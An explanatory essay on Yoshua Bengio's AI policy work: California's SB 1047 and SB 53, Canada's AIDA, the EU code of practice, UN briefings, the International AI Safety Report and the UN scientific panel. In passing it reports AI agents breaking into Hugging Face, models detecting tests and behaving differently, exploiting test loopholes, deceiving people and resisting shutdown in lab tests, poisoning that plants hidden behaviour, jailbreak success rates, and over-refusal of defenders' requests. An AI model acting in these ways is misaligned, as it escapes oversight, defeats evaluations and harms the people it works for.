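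Wiener worked on the bill with advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. After the state Senate passed it, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders on 7 August that it was "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared the bill would hurt small companies and universities. Bengio then replied in Fortune that it applied only to developers who could spend $100 million on a model. That is true, but Li's concern was partly about people who build on models that large companies give away. A company that could be held responsible for what others do with its model may decide not to release it, and researchers would then lose access even though the bill does not apply to them.

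The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. His point about smaller models is a better argument for broadening the bill than for vetoing it.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the mandatory audits and the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice, and Wiener drew on their report. The fight over SB 1047 probably made SB 53 possible, and Bengio was among the best-known supporters of the earlier bill.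 It is unclear how much his support mattered, because Hinton, Musk and many AI company employees also backed SB 1047.

He had more access in Canada but achieved less. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of C-27, a larger privacy bill. The act would have placed duties on people who build or run "high-impact" systems, but the original text left that term to be defined in later regulations. In April 2023 Bengio, then co-chair of the federal government's advisory council on AI, joined more than 70 other researchers and business people in urging Parliament to pass the act. In February 2024 he told the House of Commons industry committee that Parliament should pass it quickly.

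Many of the bill's opponents wanted stronger regulation. Civil society groups complained that the government had hardly consulted the public, and that the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry would also police it. Bengio thought an imperfect law that could be improved later was better than a long wait. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill, including this one. That left Canada with only a voluntary code for generative AI from 2023. The bill died in a political crisis unrelated to AI, so its failure is weak evidence of how persuasive Bengio was.

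### The European code of practice

Bengio's clearest influence on a binding rule is in the EU. Under the AI Act, companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It doesn't explain what counts as adequate testing or protection, so the European Commission asked independent experts to work that out in a code of practice.

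From September 2024 Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risks, one of four groups working on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote three drafts and took comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires every developer of models that pose systemic risks to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Before releasing a model, a company that signs must decide what level of risk it will accept. It must also give the Commission's AI Office a report showing that the model stays below that level, and in many cases it must bring in outside evaluators.

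Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can fine it from August 2026 if it does not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Bengio is named in the code as one of its chairs, which is clearer evidence of his influence than anyone has for the other laws. It is still hard to tell which clauses are his, because the final chapter merged the work of three groups and went through months of lobbying. Bengio and the other chairs also had to stay within an Act they had not written.

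Companies that use the EU's AI code of practice to show that they comply with European law must now assess the risk of loss of control, which was a demand in open letters in 2023. The code has no provision for slowing AI development, although Bengio's campaign began with a call for a pause.

### A ban on superintelligence and the first Security Council briefing

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bengio and the other signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. Unlike the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter, this ban would have no end date. The signatories were an unusual mix that included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security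 adviser. Bengio added that researchers must first find out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people. No government imposed the ban, which would be difficult to enforce because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligent system.

A month earlier, on 24 September 2025, he had taken a more diplomatic tone in a video briefing to the UN Security Council. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he warned of concentrated power, malicious use and loss of control, and said governments should prepare for these even if the probability was small. He asked them to pay for much more safety research and to get "substantial visibility and control" over what companies were doing. He also asked for technology to verify that countries keep their agreements, since they may not trust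 each other. That week he joined more than 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, in calling for international "red lines" that no AI developer may cross.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected all of this in the same debate. He said that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that he also counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. The General Assembly had already created a scientific panel and a yearly discussion of AI governance that August, before Bengio spoke. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes both as part of a major effort.

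### The second Security Council briefing

Bengio returned to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of more capable systems. France called the meeting, and Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke.

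Bengio was much blunter than the year before. He said that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. He told the ambassadors that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release. He said developers should also need a licence, as the makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do, and should have to carry liability insurance and report every security incident through a shared mechanism (the full text is in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Insurance might partly regulate developers, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge more for reckless behaviour. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Bengio has in mind, so licensing would still be needed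 for the worst risks.

Most of these demands go back to 2023, when the pause letter already called for audits, liability and new regulators. In 2026 he added an attack on the companies' main excuse, which is that they are caught in a race and would slow down if they could. "They can," Bengio replied, because their own choices created the race. Days later, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company can hold a model back when it wants to. Bengio's point is weaker for the industry as a whole, since a company that stops alone may fall behind a less careful one. He seems to accept this, because he told the Council not to count on the companies and asked governments for rules that would bind all of them.

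The United States again rejected global regulation. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Kratsios said that bodies like the Council should share good practices instead. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, favoured closer international cooperation and equal weight for development and security. The experience of Delangue's company complicated the case for strict safeguards. It had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself because comparable American models refused too many of the requests a defender needs to make.

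Governments have moved furthest on the demand for incident reporting. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reported that Washington and Beijing were discussing a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, and two days after the briefing the US government announced one. The talks had begun before Bengio spoke, and the incidents had given both governments a reason to want such a system. In October he and more than 400 other scientists signed another letter on the subject, calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during tests and to record each failure. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) quoted David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, who said that he and others had drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and computer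 security. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international board with similar duties.

### Time pressure and the appeal to employees

A paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement, also came out in September 2026. Bengio was one of its more than 20 authors. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) that the paper included tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations depend on the trend continuing. If this one is roughly right, ordinary legislation will be too slow, since the EU took more than four years to get from its first proposal to duties for general-purpose models.

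Bengio nevertheless said that month that he was more optimistic than many observers because public opinion was shifting. He compared the mood to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments acted quickly once they understood the danger. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ afirma que esta tecnología está llegando a un punto de inflexión* (2026) reported these remarks on 17 September. Three weeks later, Bengio wrote that he did not believe enough regulation would come in time.

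On 8 October 2026, the news site Transformer published Bengio's open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He did not condemn people who stay, and he granted that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He asked employees to consider whether they wanted to be part of it, and to leave if safety was their priority.

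Whether leaving helps depends on who replaces the people who go. If a company can easily hire someone equally good, a resignation has little effect on it, and the replacement may care less about safety. If such researchers are scarce, as high salaries suggest, a company that loses many of them will slow down or have to change its behaviour to keep the rest. The worst outcome for Bengio would be if only the cautious took his advice. Frontier models would be left to the people who worry least, and fewer potential whistleblowers would remain inside the companies. He did not answer this objection directly, although he mentioned the advantages that insiders have.

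Bengio also had an interest in the answer, since he openly told readers that LawZero and organisations like it needed "people like you". That doesn't make his advice wrong. Jacob Coxon's well-known departure from Anthropic came before the letter, in which Bengio quoted him. Later departures would be difficult to attribute to the letter, because that summer's incidents had given employees other reasons to leave.

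### Audits and limits on computing power

At the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November, Bengio again called for government controls, saying that everyone had become a guinea pig in an experiment run by a dozen people. He pointed out that aircraft makers, builders and drug companies must prove the safety of their products to independent evaluators, while AI companies still do much of the evaluation of their own systems. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reported that he wanted independent oversight and a coalition of countries to steer the technology towards the public good. In practice, independent oversight means compulsory outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 does not.

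A limit on computing power would apply before a model is built, while an audit can find out whether the model is dangerous only afterward. Pravda.Ru's *Yoshua Bengio and LawZero Advocate for Regulating Compute to Slow AI Development* describes such limits as Bengio's main mechanism for slowing AI down. It also attributes to him the view that too much hardware goes into training the next generation of models and too little into useful applications of the existing ones. The Russian site paraphrases him and is not a strong source for the details, but the general idea fits his record, since the pause letter he signed in 2023 asked governments to track large stocks of computing power.

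Computing power appeals to regulators because they can see it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which use a lot of electricity. A country could therefore check another's compliance in roughly the way inspectors check nuclear facilities. Bengio told AFP that AI needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In his October letter he recalled that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan collapsed because neither side would leave the race first. In 2025 he asked the Security Council for verification technology, which is meant to make leaving first less risky.

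A fixed limit on operations also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After three years, a company that stays within a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could build what would have taken 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would become easier for small groups to evade.

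Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure on 22 November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that he wanted companies to agree not to cross common limits until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p* penalty from training, so a model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity limit would take better algorithms into account, but a company would have to let outsiders measure its model, and perplexity misses much of what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

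Altman endorsed Pachocki's proposal. Democrats had just made large gains in the midterm elections, which improved the chances of a federal law, though Trump still opposed broad restrictions. If Congress adopts limits, it will be hard to tell whether Bengio or OpenAI persuaded it.

### Present harms and large companies

Other critics shared Mitchell's view that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models published a reply. They accused the letter's supporters of ignoring the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose what data they use and answer for what their systems do.

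Bengio argued in an interview for Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, that the choice between ethics and safety is a false one. His own record supports his argument, since he had worked on discrimination and autonomous weapons before he worried about extinction, and in his 2025 briefing to the Security Council he spoke about deepfakes and chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises. Experimental evidence supports him too. For *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about bias, disinformation and lost jobs.

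This answers the charge as it applies to public opinion. Legislators, however, have limited time, and a committee that spends its session on extinction may not get to copyright or discrimination. The laws Bengio worked on show little sign of this. The EU's Act covers discrimination in hiring as well as loss of control, and the Canadian bill was mostly about present harms.

The other charge is regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to suit themselves, here by supporting safety requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. In October 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for this, and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. The accusation came back in 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace and his main competitors agreed. According to Infobae, Bengio replied that a slowdown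 would cost the leading companies money.

That answer is incomplete, because a slowdown that binds everyone also protects whoever is ahead, and a licence costs a small company a larger share of its income. He had better evidence available from California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Their opposition would have been strange if the bill had favoured them, and its $100 million threshold left small companies out. The licensing system he proposed to the Security Council is more open to the charge of favouring existing companies. He gave no threshold for it in the speech, and a licence for frontier AI could keep out new competitors if regulators set the threshold too low or let the existing companies write the tests. Bengio also asked for "true scientific independence from the companies", which would stop them from writing the tests but would not lower the cost of a licence.

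## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report since governments agreed to it in November 2023. The report summarizes what researchers know about AI risk for governments, but it is not allowed to recommend laws, so Bengio called for new laws separately. Since March 2026 he has also co-chaired a United Nations scientific panel that works under a similar rule. He reaches more governments through these two jobs than through his letters and speeches, but he has to keep his own opinions out of the text.

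### How the report is made

Rishi Sunak's summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries there, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI systems might do serious harm. They did not agree on how likely this was or what to do about it, so they supported a shared assessment of the evidence. As host, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair the assessment, and it set up a secretariat in what is now its AI Security Institute. By then he was also a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

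The rules date from 1 February 2024 and give Bengio, as chair, a great deal of power. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he picks the writers and a group of senior advisers, and he makes the final decision on the report's scope and wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley may nominate one member, who can be an official, like Canada's chief science adviser Mona Nemer, or a university researcher. The UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominate one each. The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. If its members can't agree, Bengio decides, and anyone who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

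The report must also stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. Its writers may describe what a safety measure does and how well it works, but they can't tell a government to adopt it.

The British government said that it took inspiration from bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, but it left out the IPCC's best-known step, line-by-line approval by governments. Climate scientists write an assessment that may run to thousands of pages, and delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments then have to agree by consensus on every line of its Summary for Policymakers. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but they can't stop delegates from leaving things out. In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures showing how emissions had grown in groups of richer and poorer countries from a summary, because some feared that the figures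 would be used against them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Approval partly makes up for these drawbacks, because a government that has agreed to every line of a summary can't easily dispute the science afterwards. Bengio's report doesn't commit any government in this way, and it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of its chair. But no government can delete a finding from it, and it is much faster to produce. The IPCC takes five to seven years over each round of assessments, whereas the second AI report came out on 3 February 2026 and covered evidence published up to the end of November 2025. Bengio's arrangement seems better for a subject that changes this quickly, though it makes the report depend heavily on one person's judgement.

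### The interim report and the first full report

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, with 75 contributors. It covered only general-purpose AI. It estimated that if trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would be training some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models published in 2023, and using that power 3 to 20 times more efficiently, for a combined effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times. The contributors could not agree on what such an increase would achieve. Some thought it would produce systems as able as people at most tasks, while others thought deep learning needed new ideas first. The Independent accurately headlined its story *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*.

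The interim report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and no clear evidence that it made biological weapons easier to obtain than an internet search did. The report also described broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control. But developers understood little of how their own models worked, and every method for making them safer had known weaknesses.

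The first full report, with 96 experts and about 300 pages, followed on 29 January 2025. Its findings on misuse were more worrying than those of the interim report eight months earlier, which had found no clear evidence that AI helped people produce biological threats. OpenAI had tested its model o1, which works through a problem before answering, on plans for producing such threats, and expert judges preferred the model's plans to those of people with doctorates 72 per cent of the time. The test came from the company itself, and an attacker would also need laboratory skill and materials, which are hard to get. AI had also, with some human assistance, found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

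The International AI Safety Report stated that some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It did not settle the argument. This summary accurately describes the dispute between Bengio and LeCun, but does not show which side Bengio, the report's chair, was on. The report was blunter about safeguards, concluding that no existing method could reliably prevent even openly unsafe answers.

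The January report also introduced the "evidence dilemma", which has since become the best-known idea in the series. AI abilities can change within months, while studies of their effects take years. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to prevent the harm. The idea is useful because it covers the risks of both choices, but it doesn't establish which risk is greater, and Bengio and his critics disagree about that.

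In December 2024, after the writers had finished the report, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio could only add a note about the results at the front. A yearly report was evidently too slow, so his team began to publish shorter key updates between editions.

### The key updates of late 2025

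The first key update, on 15 October 2025, covered AI capabilities and their implications for risk. AI systems from Google and OpenAI had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems, set for the world's best school mathematicians, at gold-medal standard. Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before they answered, rather than from larger models. Several companies had added stronger protections to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers had also found that some models could tell when they were being tested and behaved differently, which makes test results less trustworthy.

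The second update, on 25 November, dealt with safeguards. The number of companies with a published safety framework had more than doubled since the start of the year. Attacks on models had become harder, but a skilled attacker who was allowed ten attempts still got past the protections about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7 per cent chance of success, and an attacker allowed fifty would succeed 97 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some defences hold however often they are tried, but the calculation shows why a defence that rarely fails gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. The update also cited an experiment in which 250 malicious documents, a tiny fraction of the training data, were enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

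### The second report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more real events to describe than its predecessors. More than 100 experts contributed to the 220-page report.

The report's clearest number on abilities is for programming, where AI agents could now reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, instead refers to tasks that take "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, because an agent that succeeds on most half-hour tasks may also finish some much longer ones, but the press release gives a stronger impression of what agents can do than the report does.

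The half-hour figure fits the longer trend. Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's coverage, mentions a study in the report which found that the length of software task AI can do doubles every seven months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/7</sup>, or about 3.3, in a year, which would turn nine minutes into thirty. If the trend held, AI would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The writers did not promise that it would, and used four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to rapid acceleration, along with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. They also emphasised that abilities were "jagged", since systems that solved olympiad problems could fail to count the objects in a picture.

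The evidence on cyberattacks had changed most. In one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in another an agent placed in the top 5 per cent of teams. Criminals and groups linked to governments were already using such tools. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] "인류 통제 벗어날 수도"…세계 석학들이 보낸 적색 경보* highlighted the finding that attackers had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion. The interim report of May 2024 had found no substantial evidence of anything like this. It left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, the same unknown that made *P*<sub>D</sub> the weakest number in Bengio's 2023 formula.

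ZDNet Korea also noted that a model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Troubleshooting is closer to practical laboratory work than writing a plan, which is what the first report measured. But the test is still a written one, and Bengio and his co-writers acknowledged that it was difficult to tell how much the need for materials and equipment would hold an attacker back.

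Other harms were common but poorly measured. One study found that 15 per cent of British adults had seen pornographic deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos, and another that 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in undressing women. Experiments showed that AI-written text could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but this had not been clearly shown outside experiments. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had a strong emotional attachment to it, which would be about a million people out of around 700 million weekly users.

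The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control narrowly, as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it, and concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause it. Five months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did not meet the report's definition, but someone who had read only the conclusion about current systems would still have been surprised. The report had correctly identified the weakness behind the break-in, warning that models had become better at recognising tests and finding loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release.

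Twelve companies had published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and a few jurisdictions were turning parts of these voluntary plans into law. Single safeguards remained easy enough to get around that the report emphasized using several at once. It also discussed how society could absorb the failures that would happen anyway, for example by protecting critical infrastructure. Bengio told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than the methods for managing its risks.

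The largest change from the first edition was a narrower scope. The 2025 report had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and his colleagues dropped all four to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. They explained that uncertainty was greatest about these risks, and that other assessments, including the UN panel's, would cover the wider effects.

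### Which governments stand behind it

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on Bengio's website, that 29 countries nominated an adviser for the report's second edition, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU. The countries include China, India, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. News stories and press releases often credit the report to "more than 30 countries", a number that includes international organisations. A country that nominates an adviser has agreed to comment on drafts but has not endorsed the findings.

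The United States is missing from the list. It had taken part in the first edition through its Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that American officials had commented on drafts of the second but declined to put their country's name to it. The department did not explain why. The Trump administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been leaving international bodies generally, as it had just left the World Health Organization. The same government could have delayed the summary or had parts of it weakened under the IPCC's consensus rule, but Bengio's rules allowed it only to withdraw, so the text came out as the writers wanted.

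The absence of the United States still matters, because most of the leading developers are American and no other government has as much power over them. China remained a participant, and the state-run China Daily approvingly highlighted the report's description of China's AI safety framework and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

The report has no permanent institution behind it. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found "a suitable long-term international home", and it extended Bengio's term as chair to the end of 2025. He stayed on for the second edition, and the staff still came from the British institute and from Mila. The team writes for summits that have hosts until 2028, so later editions would have an audience. But unless another home is found, Britain would have to keep paying for a report whose largest potential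 user has withdrawn. The UN, which might seem the natural home, now has its own panel.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. The secretary-general, António Guterres, chose a list, and the Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026, this time by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending press freedom and has spent a decade studying how social media spreads lies.

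Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the panel covers benefits as well as risks. Its subjects include farming, education, human rights and the environment, but it may not examine military uses. It serves all 193 UN member states, while the report began with the countries invited to Bletchley. The General Assembly chose the panel's members, whereas Bengio appoints the report's writers himself. No more than two panel members may share a nationality, and all serve for three years and must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The panel can also issue short briefs on single topics. Like the report, it may not recommend policy, and neither the UN nor its member states can review or change the findings.

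The two bodies also settle disagreements differently. For the safety report, Bengio can hear everyone and then decide. On the panel, 40 people from 37 countries had to agree, and Ressa said at the launch that such a group moves towards the centre instead of towards the most alarming claim. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Requiring agreement makes the findings harder to dismiss as one camp's opinion, but the panel may leave out a serious risk because a few members doubt it.

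Ressa said that the panel's members, most of whom were strangers in February, wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about six weeks. They published it on 1 July, with figures up to May. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Exam scores are a weak guide to useful work, as the *International AI Safety Report* had warned in February, so the panel's other measure is more informative. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a doubling every four to seven months in the software tasks that agents can do. That is an increase of between about 3.3 and eight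 times over a year, so the rate of progress remains very uncertain even within the panel's range.

The panel gave more attention to power than the safety report does. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. Companies and other private organisations produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. American institutions made 59 of these models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Bengio told reporters that other countries will catch up if AI progress stops soon, but that if it continues at its present rate the gap will grow, and economic and military power may become more concentrated as well.

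The panel's position on control was close to the February report's. Ressa said that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions, and that these systems had deceived people and resisted being shut down in laboratory tests. The two documents differ a little on mental health. The February report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental health problems. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel documented links between flattering chatbots and severe harm. These findings are compatible, since a link does not establish a cause, but they would probably leave a health minister with different impressions.

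The panel also acknowledged that it could not draw confident conclusions about jobs, economic growth or AI's use of energy and water, partly because developers control the data and report it in different ways. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* noted that a fuller report was due in 2027. Briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work were expected first.

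### The Geneva dialogue

Five days after the launch, all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly discussion that the General Assembly had created along with the panel. Scientists establish the facts and governments then debate what to do, a division meant to protect both. At the launch, Guterres told governments not to wait, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

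Preparations had taken six months and produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with acquiring computing power, skills and institutions, while most other groups ranked safety first. The panel's evidence can't resolve that difference. Poorer countries have good reason to put capacity-building first, since they may get little of the benefit from AI and have almost no influence over how companies in California or Beijing build it. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative wanted a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom on rules.

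At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised later that month, participants' views were mixed but mostly favourable. Several thought the panel's report had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence the subject. Others found the discussion abstract. They also noted that the panel's members serve three-year terms, but the Assembly has so far authorised only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel could therefore still be producing evidence for the dialogues after they have ended.

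### Whether governments have acted on the evidence

A report that is not allowed to make recommendations can still affect decisions by changing what officials believe. This effect is hard to prove, because an official who changed a decision after reading the report would rarely say so, and another might cite it to justify a decision already made.

The report's best test so far was the Paris summit of February 2025, where its evidence did not move governments towards a common position. Bengio's team wrote the first full report for the summit, which opened less than two weeks after publication. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The final declaration included little about the dangers the report described, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. The British government, which had commissioned the report and was paying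 for its secretariat, complained that the declaration was too vague about global governance and national security, so it may have wanted more on risk.

The interim report was better received in Seoul. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, predicted that it would play "a substantial role" there, and the governments welcomed it in their statements. But it had been public for only four days, and the companies that made safety promises in Seoul had begun negotiating them before it was published.

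There is a stronger case that the International AI Safety Report influenced legislation in California. The group of experts that advised Governor Newsom after his veto of SB 1047 cited the first full report in its own report, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both. Senator Wiener then drew on the group's advice for SB 53. This connects the International AI Safety Report to a law, but only indirectly, and the Californian experts used many other sources. Wiener had also been trying to regulate frontier models since before the interim report appeared.

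The EU's code of practice resembles Bengio's report more closely. The report has sections on all four risks that companies must assess under the code. Bengio may have brought ideas from the report to the code, but he helped to write both, and the AI Act had already mentioned most of these risks in 2024, so the code might have included the same ideas without the report.

Politicians who praise the report tend to cite its existence. In September 2025, David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Security Council what his country was doing about AI. He listed the report and its British secretariat and added that Bengio was in the room (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*), but he named nothing that Britain had done differently because of the findings. The advisers on the report's panel are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and this work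 may have effects that aren't visible outside ministries.

The UN panel has had much less time. On the day of its launch, an Al Jazeera reporter pointed out that the US government had recently taken two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, out of use and had restored access the night before. He asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine such models before release. Bengio replied, as he did all morning, that making recommendations was not the panel's job. The episode shows how far the panel is from the important decisions, since the US government acted on its own authority while the panel's 40 scientists were finishing their report.

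Neither body has demonstrably changed a government's decisions, but both have changed how governments talk about AI. The evidence dilemma now comes up in speeches by people who have probably not read the report. The IPCC's history is a reason for both patience and concern. Its first assessment, in 1990, helped prepare the way for the UN climate convention of 1992, but emissions kept rising for decades afterwards.

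An AFP reporter made this comparison at the launch. She said that the IPCC had spent its early years describing the science and that it hadn't worked, and asked whether the panel shouldn't be allowed to recommend something. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He cited the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised a clean separation. Earlier in the briefing, Ressa had given the Al Jazeera reporter a more practical reason, which was that Washington, Beijing and Manila can all use a report without recommendations.

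### Whether the chair can be neutral

The separation is harder to maintain in Bengio's case. In October 2025, about three months before the second safety report came out, he signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026, while co-chair of the UN panel, he told the Security Council that its members faced "an unprecedented threat" and asked for licensing. He also leads LawZero, which governments partly fund. A finding that current safeguards are inadequate supports both his campaign and his laboratory's case for more money.

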